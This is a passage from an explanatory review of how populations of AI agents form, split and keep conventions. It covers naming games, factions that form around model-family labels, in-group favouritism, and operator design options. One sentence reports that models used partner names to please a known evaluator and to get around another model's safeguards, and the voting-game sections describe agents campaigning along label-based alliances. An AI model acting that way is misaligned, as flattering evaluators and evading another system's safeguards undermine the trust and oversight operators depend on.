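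These were one-off choices, so they can explain why families start out different but not why the differences last. Saab and Abdallah tried to remove each family's default preferences from the similarity measure before pairing agents. None of the 189 runs ended in consensus. Default preferences alone do not seem to explain the lasting groups, although the comparison is imperfect because the change also reduced the number of conversations.

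### Contact without agreement

Some mixed populations stayed divided even when agents from different families met all the time. Saab and Abdallah built several groups of ten around the larger Qwen models and gave the agents a memory of three meetings. With random partners, the results were:

| Population | Runs ending in consensus | Runs with lasting consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen only (32B, 14B and 7B) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
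| Qwen with two TinyLlama agents | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen with two Yi agents | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen (32B and 14B), Yi and TinyLlama | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen (32B and 7B), Yi and TinyLlama | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On their own, with memory and random partners, Yi agents reached consensus in 17 of 18 runs. They had difficulty coordinating only when mixed with agents from other model families.

The last population in the table repeatedly ended with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel", divided by family. The earlier models would not predict this, because neither sorting nor a marker protects the smaller group's convention. Partners are random, so each "vel" agent meets the other in only 11% of its meetings. If it switched to "sol", it would match its partner in 89%.

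The convention survived because agents rarely adopted labels from other families. After meeting an agent from another family that used a different label, a Yi agent used that label in the next round only 1.5% to 3% of the time. Agents from the other families adopted a Yi agent's label 0.4% to 5.7% of the time. Over 200 rounds, a Yi agent would have tried the majority's label a few times without keeping it.

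Tests of single agents are consistent with this. After three meetings that all showed "sol", Yi favoured that label in only 15 of 30 tests, while every Qwen model did so in all 30. TinyLlama followed "sol" every time but never followed "vel", so the population could not easily settle on "vel", the Yi agents' label, either. Yi had no strong initial preference for "vel", which suggests that slow learning mattered more here than a different initial preference.

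Three runs per population are too few to tell how common such combinations are, and larger models may learn more readily from their partners. But Saab and Abdallah think more contact is unlikely to lead to a single convention among agents that already meet often and still ignore each other's labels.

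## What happens when AI agents can see which model their partner is?

In the naming games described so far, a language-model agent knew nothing about its partner except the partner's choices. Adding a word or two to the prompt can give each agent a visible marker, such as the name of its model family. When Del Giudice and colleagues did this, groups of agents split along the labels, even when the labels were false or were only colours. The splits made joint decisions slower and less likely. It is less clear whether these splits would grow into separate conventions, because each game ended as soon as the group completed its task.

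### Two voting games

Groups of 9 agents had three model families, groups of 12 had four, and groups of 25 had five. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen, with GLM added only in the largest groups. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, while others had uneven splits, such as four, three and two.

In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent a short message to two agents of its choice, who also learned how it had voted. There were two games:

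- **Leader Election:** the agents choose one of themselves to speak for the group. A candidate needs at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
- **Exclusion:** the agents vote to remove one agent at a time, which takes about two thirds of the votes. A group of nine with three agents per family succeeds once only three remain. The limit is 20 rounds, or 30 for groups of 25.

Neither game rewards agents for siding with their own family. The researchers varied only the labels in the prompt. Without labels, an agent saw a list of numbered agents. With true labels, it also saw everyone's family, including its own. With false labels, the prompt listed every agent under the wrong family. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

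### Measuring whether agreement follows the labels

To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues looked at who voted like whom. For each pair of agents, i and j, they calculated how often a message from i preceded a matching vote by j:

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j)

If agent 1 writes to agent 4 in five rounds, and agent 4's next vote matches agent 1's in three of them, the link from 1 to 4 has a strength of 0.6.

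The researchers then compared the average strength of same-label and different-label links between agents. In Leader Election with nine agents, equally sized families and true labels, same-label links were about 2.5 times as strong. As a second test, a program grouped the agents into clusters by how many of their votes had matched, without using the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how closely these clusters follow the labels. It is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The researchers counted a setting as factional only if both measures were clearly above chance.

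Neither measure separates whom agents write to from whose votes they follow. In the first, a pair that never communicates counts as zero, and in the second, more messages create more opportunities for a match. The factions could therefore come from agents writing mostly to their own group, following its votes more readily, or both.

Del Giudice and colleagues also checked how likely each model was to repeat the votes of different peers. In groups of 12 with labels, agents were more likely to repeat the votes of peers who shared their label. This suggests that their behaviour depended on the labels, although agents who had heard mostly from peers with their own label might show the same tendency.

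### Factions form around false labels too

Factions formed in all 24 settings with family names, 12 true and 12 false, and in none of the 12 settings without labels. The table shows the range of AMI scores across group sizes and compositions.

| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **No labels** | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| **True families** | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| **False families** | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
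| **Colours unrelated to family** | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

When the prompt gave agents false family labels, the clusters met the criterion for following real families in only two of 12 settings. Both settings had families of four, three and two agents. With these sizes, any complete reshuffling of the labels gives at least one whole family the same false label, so the real and false groupings overlap. These factions therefore had a different cause from the divisions that arose when a program paired agents by hidden similarity.

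The agents mostly identified themselves by their labels. When the researchers asked models with a false label which family they belonged to, 78% of answers repeated the label and 11% named the true family. Without a label, only 35% of answers were correct.

The agents' response to the colours contrasts with the experiment in which people wore blue or yellow hats and almost always ignored them. Those people could not talk to each other, whereas the agents could campaign. In the groups of 12, no message named a model family when there were no labels, but about a third of Exclusion messages and 60% of Leader Election messages did when agents had true labels. One Qwen agent, labelled as Gemma, campaigned for the GPT side in an election it described as a race between "the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front". Labels can therefore also organise alliances among agents with different labels.

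The strength of the factions depended on which models were in the group. When the researchers left Gemma out of groups of 9 and 12, AMI with true labels fell from 0.30–0.53 to 0.22–0.27 in Leader Election and from 0.59–0.76 to 0.40–0.54 in Exclusion.

### What the factions cost

On average, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and their success rate was 81% instead of 96%.

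| Game | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Average rounds without labels | Average rounds with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader Election** | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| **Exclusion** | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

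The average success rates leave out the last row, where almost every group failed anyway. Including that row would make the averages 81% without labels and 67% with labels, a drop of about the same size.

The agents had to single out one of many similar candidates, and they could have done this without labels by all voting for the agent with the lowest number. Labels could in principle have helped, but they probably also made it attractive to vote for "one of ours", which points each group towards a different candidate.

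The prompts may have encouraged agents to form factions. In Leader Election, agents read that the leader would speak for the group and relay humans' orders to it. In Exclusion, they read that "you" win once few enough agents remain, with no mention of whether those already removed would share the win. The number of survivors also equalled the size of the smallest family, so agents who saw the labels could work out that one family might survive intact. These features may have given agents a reason to use the labels, but they can't create factions by themselves, since they were also present without labels.

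Factions also formed when there was a right answer. Del Giudice and colleagues gave groups 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test and had them elect a leader whose answer would count. With true labels, success fell from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. A group also failed if it elected nobody, so the drop may not mean that the agents reasoned less well.

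### Factions are not yet separate conventions

Two greeting customs can both work in one town because each greeting involves only two people. In the voting games, the whole group needs one decision, so two factions that keep backing different candidates both fail. This is closer to a failure to coordinate between groups than to two working conventions.

It was often temporary, too. Even with true labels, 84% to 96% of Leader Election groups agreed on a leader within 20 rounds. The game then ended, so we don't know whether the same factions would have formed again for the next decision.

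A better test would pair agents with visible labels over thousands of rounds and reward them whenever they chose the same word. If agents with each label kept using a different word among themselves, the labels would be sustaining separate conventions. No published study appears to have found this as of early December 2026. The long naming games run by Passaro and colleagues and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had no labels.

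*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models are less willing to follow a majority from another group, even when the groups are just called "Blue" and "Green". This reluctance was stronger than their extra willingness to follow their own group. In a naming game, it could help a small group keep its own word even if its members constantly meet a majority that uses a different one. It could also stop the groups from ever settling on a shared word for meetings between them.

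Visible model names can also make agents behave more alike. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), the similarity of agents' behaviour rose from 0.56 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the same profile, when they saw real names such as LLaMA 4 Maverick instead of neutral ones such as Agent-A. This does not contradict the voting results, because agents can behave alike in general and still support different candidates.

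### When favouring one's own group has a price

An agent loses nothing directly by voting for a member of its own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that this matters a great deal. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then used a series of separate decisions to measure favouritism, which is the number of points an agent gives to its own group minus the number it gives to the other.

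Among the 12 OpenAI models that clearly responded to a label alone, the label produced about 6 points of favouritism when agents could not keep any points for themselves, and about 2 when they could. Experience then mattered more. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, having played the ten rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points, and agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's label.

Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented records to find out what the agents had learned. The table shows the resulting favouritism for four models. The choices did not show labels, but agents could recognise individuals from the record.

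| Model | Record shows each group favouring itself | Record shows equal sharing | Record shows the agent's group favouring the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of the models copied whatever pattern they had seen, including one that favoured the other group. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

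A pattern can sustain itself if agents copy what they see. GPT-6 Astra shared equally in 590 of 592 replies when it played the ten rounds with copies of itself. It started with equal shares, so its record contained only equal shares. The same model showed strong favouritism after reading a record full of favouritism. Either pattern could therefore presumably last, depending on how the group started, as with conventions. But Chen's game is not a coordination game, because the agents copied each other without any reward for matching.

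Labels helped extend the pattern to new partners. After changing groups, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to a stranger with their new label than to one with their old label. With partners they knew, the stronger models relied instead on how those partners had treated them. When an insider had been stingy to them and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Markers may therefore matter most among agents who rarely meet the same partner twice.

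The size of these effects depends on the prompt. A plain-prose version removed the effect of experience on several small and mid-sized models. Chen also followed the agents for at most a few dozen rounds. The closest experiment to a long run with visible labels may be one by Lee, which Chen describes. Lee switched labels on and off over 500 turns and found that trust within groups reinforced itself, but this result concerns trust rather than conventions.

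### Playing against a copy

From a model name, an agent can also work out whether its partner is a copy of itself. This should be useful, because a copy facing the same question will probably come up with the same answer. If a model gives answer r with probability pᵣ, two independent copies agree with probability

Σ pᵣ²

Suppose a model asked to name a city says Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20%. It will match a copy of itself 68% of the time, but a model with the opposite preferences only 32% of the time. If partners had to give different answers, the copies would succeed 32% of the time and the models with opposite preferences 68%.

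Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this pattern in 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour, and varied whether they rewarded matching or differing answers. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Partners | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
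|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of the same model were best at matching and worst at differing. Their prompts described the partner only as "another LLM", so both effects came from the models' similarity and not from knowing about it. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they faced an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching game and fell by 2.0 in the differing game. Both changes are in the helpful direction, but neither is clearly different from zero. However, models that do not reason step by step did benefit significantly from the information in the differing game.

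This is the reverse of the voting games, where the label mattered and the real model hardly did. One likely reason is that the models here each answered once, without any contact, so their default preferences decided the outcome. The voting agents had no obvious default candidate and had many rounds to persuade each other to take sides.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their partner was running the same model. The models played one-off games without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as a standard benchmark for players who cannot coordinate. In games where the partners had to choose different actions, three Gemma models scored below −0.5, which means they usually chose the same one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The study did not compare these models with ones that lacked the information,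 so the scores don't show whether knowing about the copy helped or hurt.

Partners who must take different roles need something to tell them apart, like the dark and light markers in the bargaining models. A model name cannot assign roles to two copies of the same model, because both have the same name.

Knowing that its partner is a copy of itself can also change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to coordination. In Long and Teplica (2025), *The AI in the Mirror*, models decided how many of their ten points to contribute to a common pool. Being told that they were playing against themselves changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Most models gave less if the prompt asked both players to pursue the common good, and more if it asked both to pursue their own payoff. When the researchers reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the partner's name every round, the average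 changes shrank to 1.3 points or less.

### Sorting without learning on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, agents can also end up among agents like themselves without responding to a label. Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents post in forums on particular topics. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents in 42 of these forums over about 18 weeks.

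The forums' vocabularies became less alike. Li and colleagues compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Saab and Abdallah used to pair agents. The average divergence between pairs of forums rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last. Posts within the same forum became significantly more similar in meaning in 12 forums and significantly less similar in eight.

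Newcomers already fit the forum they joined. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to that forum, compared with 0.34 to another forum chosen at random. Agents whose posts were more typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer, averaging 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Agents who stayed active for at least ten weeks did not become significantly more alike in any of the forums that had converged overall, which suggests that the convergence did not come from agents gradually learning to write like their neighbours.

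This is a form of sorted interaction, since agents mostly encounter others who already write as they do. Forum topic sorts the agents, much as location does in Sugden's social space, and no agent needs to see another's model name. On Moltbook, a forum's language can change because different agents are posting there, whereas in the earlier models of sorting, people kept a convention because switching would make them fail to match.

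These vocabularies may not be conventions. A forum about a digital currency will use different words from one about philosophy because it discusses different things. If the forums had separate conventions, they would use different words for the same thing, which the study did not test. The data also lack the agents' system prompts, some of which may have directed agents to particular forums. Public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted in, but they may include little of what is in the prompts.

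Forums with a larger share of newcomers became less uniform over time, or converged more slowly, than those with a stable membership. This doesn't fit well with the explanation based on arrivals and departures, since one might expect the opposite if well-matched newcomers were the main cause. Li and colleagues suggest that a forum needs a stable core before a distinctive language can form, so attracting similar agents may not be enough unless some stay.

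## Should systems of many AI models show markers, hide them or share one convention?

A company that builds a system from several model families has more control over its agents' conventions than a town has over how its residents greet each other. The company decides what agents learn about each other, which agents work together, and how much of their behaviour to fix in advance. It can combine these choices, for example by hiding model names and requiring one file format.

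### Hiding model names

In the voting games, agents split into factions when they could see model names, even false ones. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore recommend that agents see only descriptions of what their partners can do. The orchestrator, the program that assigns the work, would keep the names so that the operator can still send tasks to suitable models and trace errors. Hiding the names could also save many tokens, the units of text that models process. Groups with true labels used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success as groups without labels.

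However, they did not test such descriptions, and a description could itself become a label, since even colours were enough to create factions. If every Qwen agent is "strong at code" and every Gemma agent is "strong at images", the descriptions divide the group exactly as the names would.

Agents may also recognise each other by their writing. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models to identify which family had written a text. The models were best at recognising their own family. They identified 34% of the models released before their own training data ended, but only 15% of newer ones. This recognition may have little effect on factions. In the voting games without labels, models still found messages from their own family slightly more predictable, but no factions formed.

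Removing labels has also helped in debates, where agents compare answers and then revise them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, showed each copy of a model its own previous answer and one other copy's. Since the agents were all copies, neither answer deserved more weight on average. But when two Qwen-32B agents disagreed on a general-knowledge test, they adopted the other's answer 61 percentage points more often than they kept their own. Without the labels "self" and "peer", the gap was 2 points. Removing labels would not suit a naming game, where an agent must know which choice was its partner's in order to follow it.

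### What agents could learn from a name

A name is useful if an agent can use it to decide how to treat its partner. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, one model explained maths problems to another. Giving the explainer the solver's name raised accuracy by up to 10% for weaker solvers, apparently because the explanations became more structured, but made little difference for stronger ones. Models also used names to please a known evaluator and to get around another model's safeguards, so operators have a security reason to hide them.

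More recent models still differ in ways that a partner could use. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents contributed to a common fund to avoid a possible shared loss. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than each of the four other models when they played together. A partner who knew this could have contributed less. But no model kept everything for itself when that would have earned it the most, so agents might not fully use such knowledge. They did respond to how their partners behaved. When partners always gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. A record of a partner's behaviour may therefore provide much of the information that a name would.

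An operator could also tell agents how similar they are without naming anyone. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, using a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Without a similarity score, eight of nine models almost always defected. Six of them cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it was high enough. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but less at higher scores.

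Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so a false score could mislead them. In games closer to pure coordination, the scores mattered mostly when they were low. Agents had no opportunity to form factions in these games, so it is unclear whether similarity scores would be safer than names.

A third possibility is for agents to work out what they need to know about a partner during the interaction. The agents in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) estimate how many steps ahead a new partner is reasoning and adjust their own reasoning to match.

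### Keeping the families in contact

When a program paired only agents with similar preferences, populations often stayed divided. The obvious remedy is to mix partners deliberately, which helps even if agents don't meet everyone. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents based on the model QwQ. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, agreement took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as when anyone could meet anyone, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long.

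If an operator changes which agents can meet in order to speed up agreement, the agents may also settle on a different convention. Populations based on GPT-4o nearly always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but usually chose "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

More contact ends a rare convention only if agents learn from the partners they meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their Gemini agents usually chose the best reply to what recent partners had done, so more contact should end a rare convention among agents like these.

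But the Yi agents in an earlier experiment kept "vel" even though most of their partners used "sol". If models keep their own label like this, more contact only produces more failed meetings. Before relying on contact, an operator could show each model a short record in which every partner used the same unfamiliar label, and check whether the model adopts it.

### Training agents to follow several conventions

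Agents could instead learn several conventions and use whichever suits their partner. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to do this without any labels. Their agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error, not language models. The training has four steps:

1. Each network in a first group learns the task by playing with itself, and settles on one fixed convention.
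2. A program pairs these networks with each other and uses their scores to work out which ones share a convention.
3. Each network in a second group trains with partners from some of the conventions but not all, so it can adapt only within that range.
4. The final agent trains with partners from both groups.

An invented example shows how the second step works. The numbers are the scores that four networks achieve together.

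| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Network 2** | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Network 3** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Network 4** | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Networks 1 and 2 do well and badly with the same partners, so they share a convention. Networks 3 and 4 share another, which is worth less. One version of the program groups networks whose rows look alike. Another looks for numbers that reproduce the whole table:

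score of i and j ≈ Σₛ zᵢₛ wₛ zⱼₛ

Here zᵢₛ is how strongly network i belongs to convention s, and wₛ is the score two followers of that convention get together. Neither version requires knowing what the networks do. An operator could in principle make the same kind of table for language models to show which ones work well together, regardless of their names.

Only the third step is new. An agent that trains only with inflexible partners learns to give way at once, because no partner ever follows its lead, but one that also trains with partly flexible partners learns to try a better convention first. When a partner insisted on the worst convention, the ConventionPlay agent tried others for three to six turns before giving in, while most other agents gave in within three.

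Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three tasks: choosing the same action, meeting at the same landmark, and assembling an object together. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the version that compares rows and for the best of seven alternatives in each case. When conventions differ in value, even a perfect agent would score below 100, because some partners know only the less valuable ones.

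| Task | Value of the conventions | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best alternative | Flexible partners: ConventionPlay | Flexible partners: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same action** | Equal | 94 | 96 | 86 | 72 |
| | Different | 37 | 37 | 53 | 48 |
| **Same landmark** | Equal | 91 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| | Different | 61 | 56 | 66 | 54 |
| **Assembly** | Equal | 83 | 90 | 83 | 83 |
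| | Different | 45 | 44 | 54 | 14 |

Sriraman and colleagues report that when conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay gained 10–50% with flexible partners and lost up to 5% with fixed ones. The biggest gain came in the assembly task, where other agents often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit. If all conventions are equally good, as with greetings, there is no better one to look for. In that case, ConventionPlay lost up to 7 points with fixed partners and clearly helped with flexible ones in only one task.

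When some conventions were rare in the training population, giving every convention equal weight raised scores by up to 40%. In a system where one model family is much more common than the rest, an agent that trains mostly with that family may therefore cope badly with the others.

The tests used only two players and five to eight conventions, and the researchers told the program how many conventions to look for. Language models may also need more help to keep a separate convention for each partner. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of models repeatedly described things to each other. People doing this shorten their descriptions and develop their own expressions, like the students who called a picture "PowerPoint". The models succeeded at the task but put in the same effort throughout, and their wording overlapped no more than it did in artificial pairs with no shared history.

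### One convention for everybody

The simplest option is to write one convention into every agent's instructions. Every meeting then succeeds, and agents don't need names or practice with different partners. For date formats or file names, variety seems to offer little benefit. One risk is that a small, determined group can shift a convention that a whole population shares.

A more common worry is that agents that do everything the same way will also produce the same ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. They ran this three times with each of five models and converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote moved only slightly from where it started before the change levelled off. Human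 discussions on Reddit ranged more widely, even when the researchers matched the topic and the amount of text.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this, because although the agents mostly stopped exploring, a direct measure of the range of meanings they expressed fell only slightly. Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including different prompts, more random output and a mixture of model families, and none reliably broadened the conversation. Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words with the most random output as with the least random, but its range of meanings shrank. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

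These results do not show that sharing a convention narrows agents' ideas, because the agents had nothing to coordinate on and a single model talking to itself levelled off in the same way. The models could also still be told apart by their text. The experiment does give operators less reason to expect that combining several model families will alone keep ideas varied.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study a related loss of variety among people who write with a language model. In their mathematical model, author i prefers a style rᵢ and gives a weight λ to the language model's style, q. In the long run, the author writes in the style

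(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

If λ is 0.8 for everyone, only a fifth of the original difference between any two authors remains. Retraining the language model on what the authors write changes the style they converge towards, but not how much they differ. Giving each author a personal model preserves more variety. If a share ρ of each model's new training text comes from its own author and the rest from everybody, the fraction of the original difference that remains is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). With λ at 0.8, a third of the difference remains when ρ is 0.5, and all of it remains when ρ is 1.

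The authors may also conform more than is good for them as a group. Let b be the benefit of writing close to the shared style, c the cost of departing from one's own, and θ the value of being different from others. In a simplified case where everyone has the same values and b is greater than 2θ, each author chooses

λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

but the best choice for the group replaces θ with 2θ. If b is 3 and both c and θ are 1, authors choose 0.67, while 0.5 would be best. Each author ignores the fact that being distinctive also helps others to stand out. If θ is zero, the two values are equal, and conformity is simply useful standardisation.

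Thejaswi and colleagues support this with simulations of human writers, not data on real ones. But θ is a useful test for AI systems too. It is close to zero for a file format and probably well above zero for proposed solutions to a hard problem. An operator can therefore standardise how agents report their answers without pushing them towards the same answers.

### Which option wins as contact rises

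All numbers in this example are invented. A system contains two model families, North with 60% of the agents and South with 40%. Each writes its results in its own format. Matching formats adds 0.5 to each agent's payoff. South agents also gain 0.2 whenever they use their own format, because it suits their model better. Training agents to handle both formats and work out which one a partner uses lowers each agent's payoff by 0.05 per meeting.

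If each family uses its own format with everybody, the miscoordination formula gives a failure rate of 2 × e × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48e. The average losses per agent per meeting, compared with a system in which everyone matches and keeps their own format, are:

- **Own format with everybody:** 0.48e × 0.5 = 0.24e.
- **Both formats:** 0.05 + 0.048e, because South agents switch to North's format in the 60% × e of their meetings that are with North agents.
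- **North's format for everybody:** 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, because South agents never use their own.

| e | Meetings between families | Own format with everybody | Both formats | North's format for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 5% | **0.024** | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| **0.4** | 19% | 0.096 | **0.069** | 0.080 |
| **0.8** | 38% | 0.192 | 0.088 | **0.080** |

Separate formats are best while e is below about 0.26, flexible agents are best from there to about 0.63, and a single format is best above that. South might keep its own format even when a single one would be better for the system. At e = 0.8, South agents still meet each other more than half the time, so none would gain by switching alone.

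Visible model names could change the result by making it easier to choose the right format. If they reduced the payoff penalty for flexibility from 0.05 to 0.01, flexible agents would be the best option whenever e is above about 0.05. But factions that lowered payoffs by more than 0.04 per meeting would cancel that gain.
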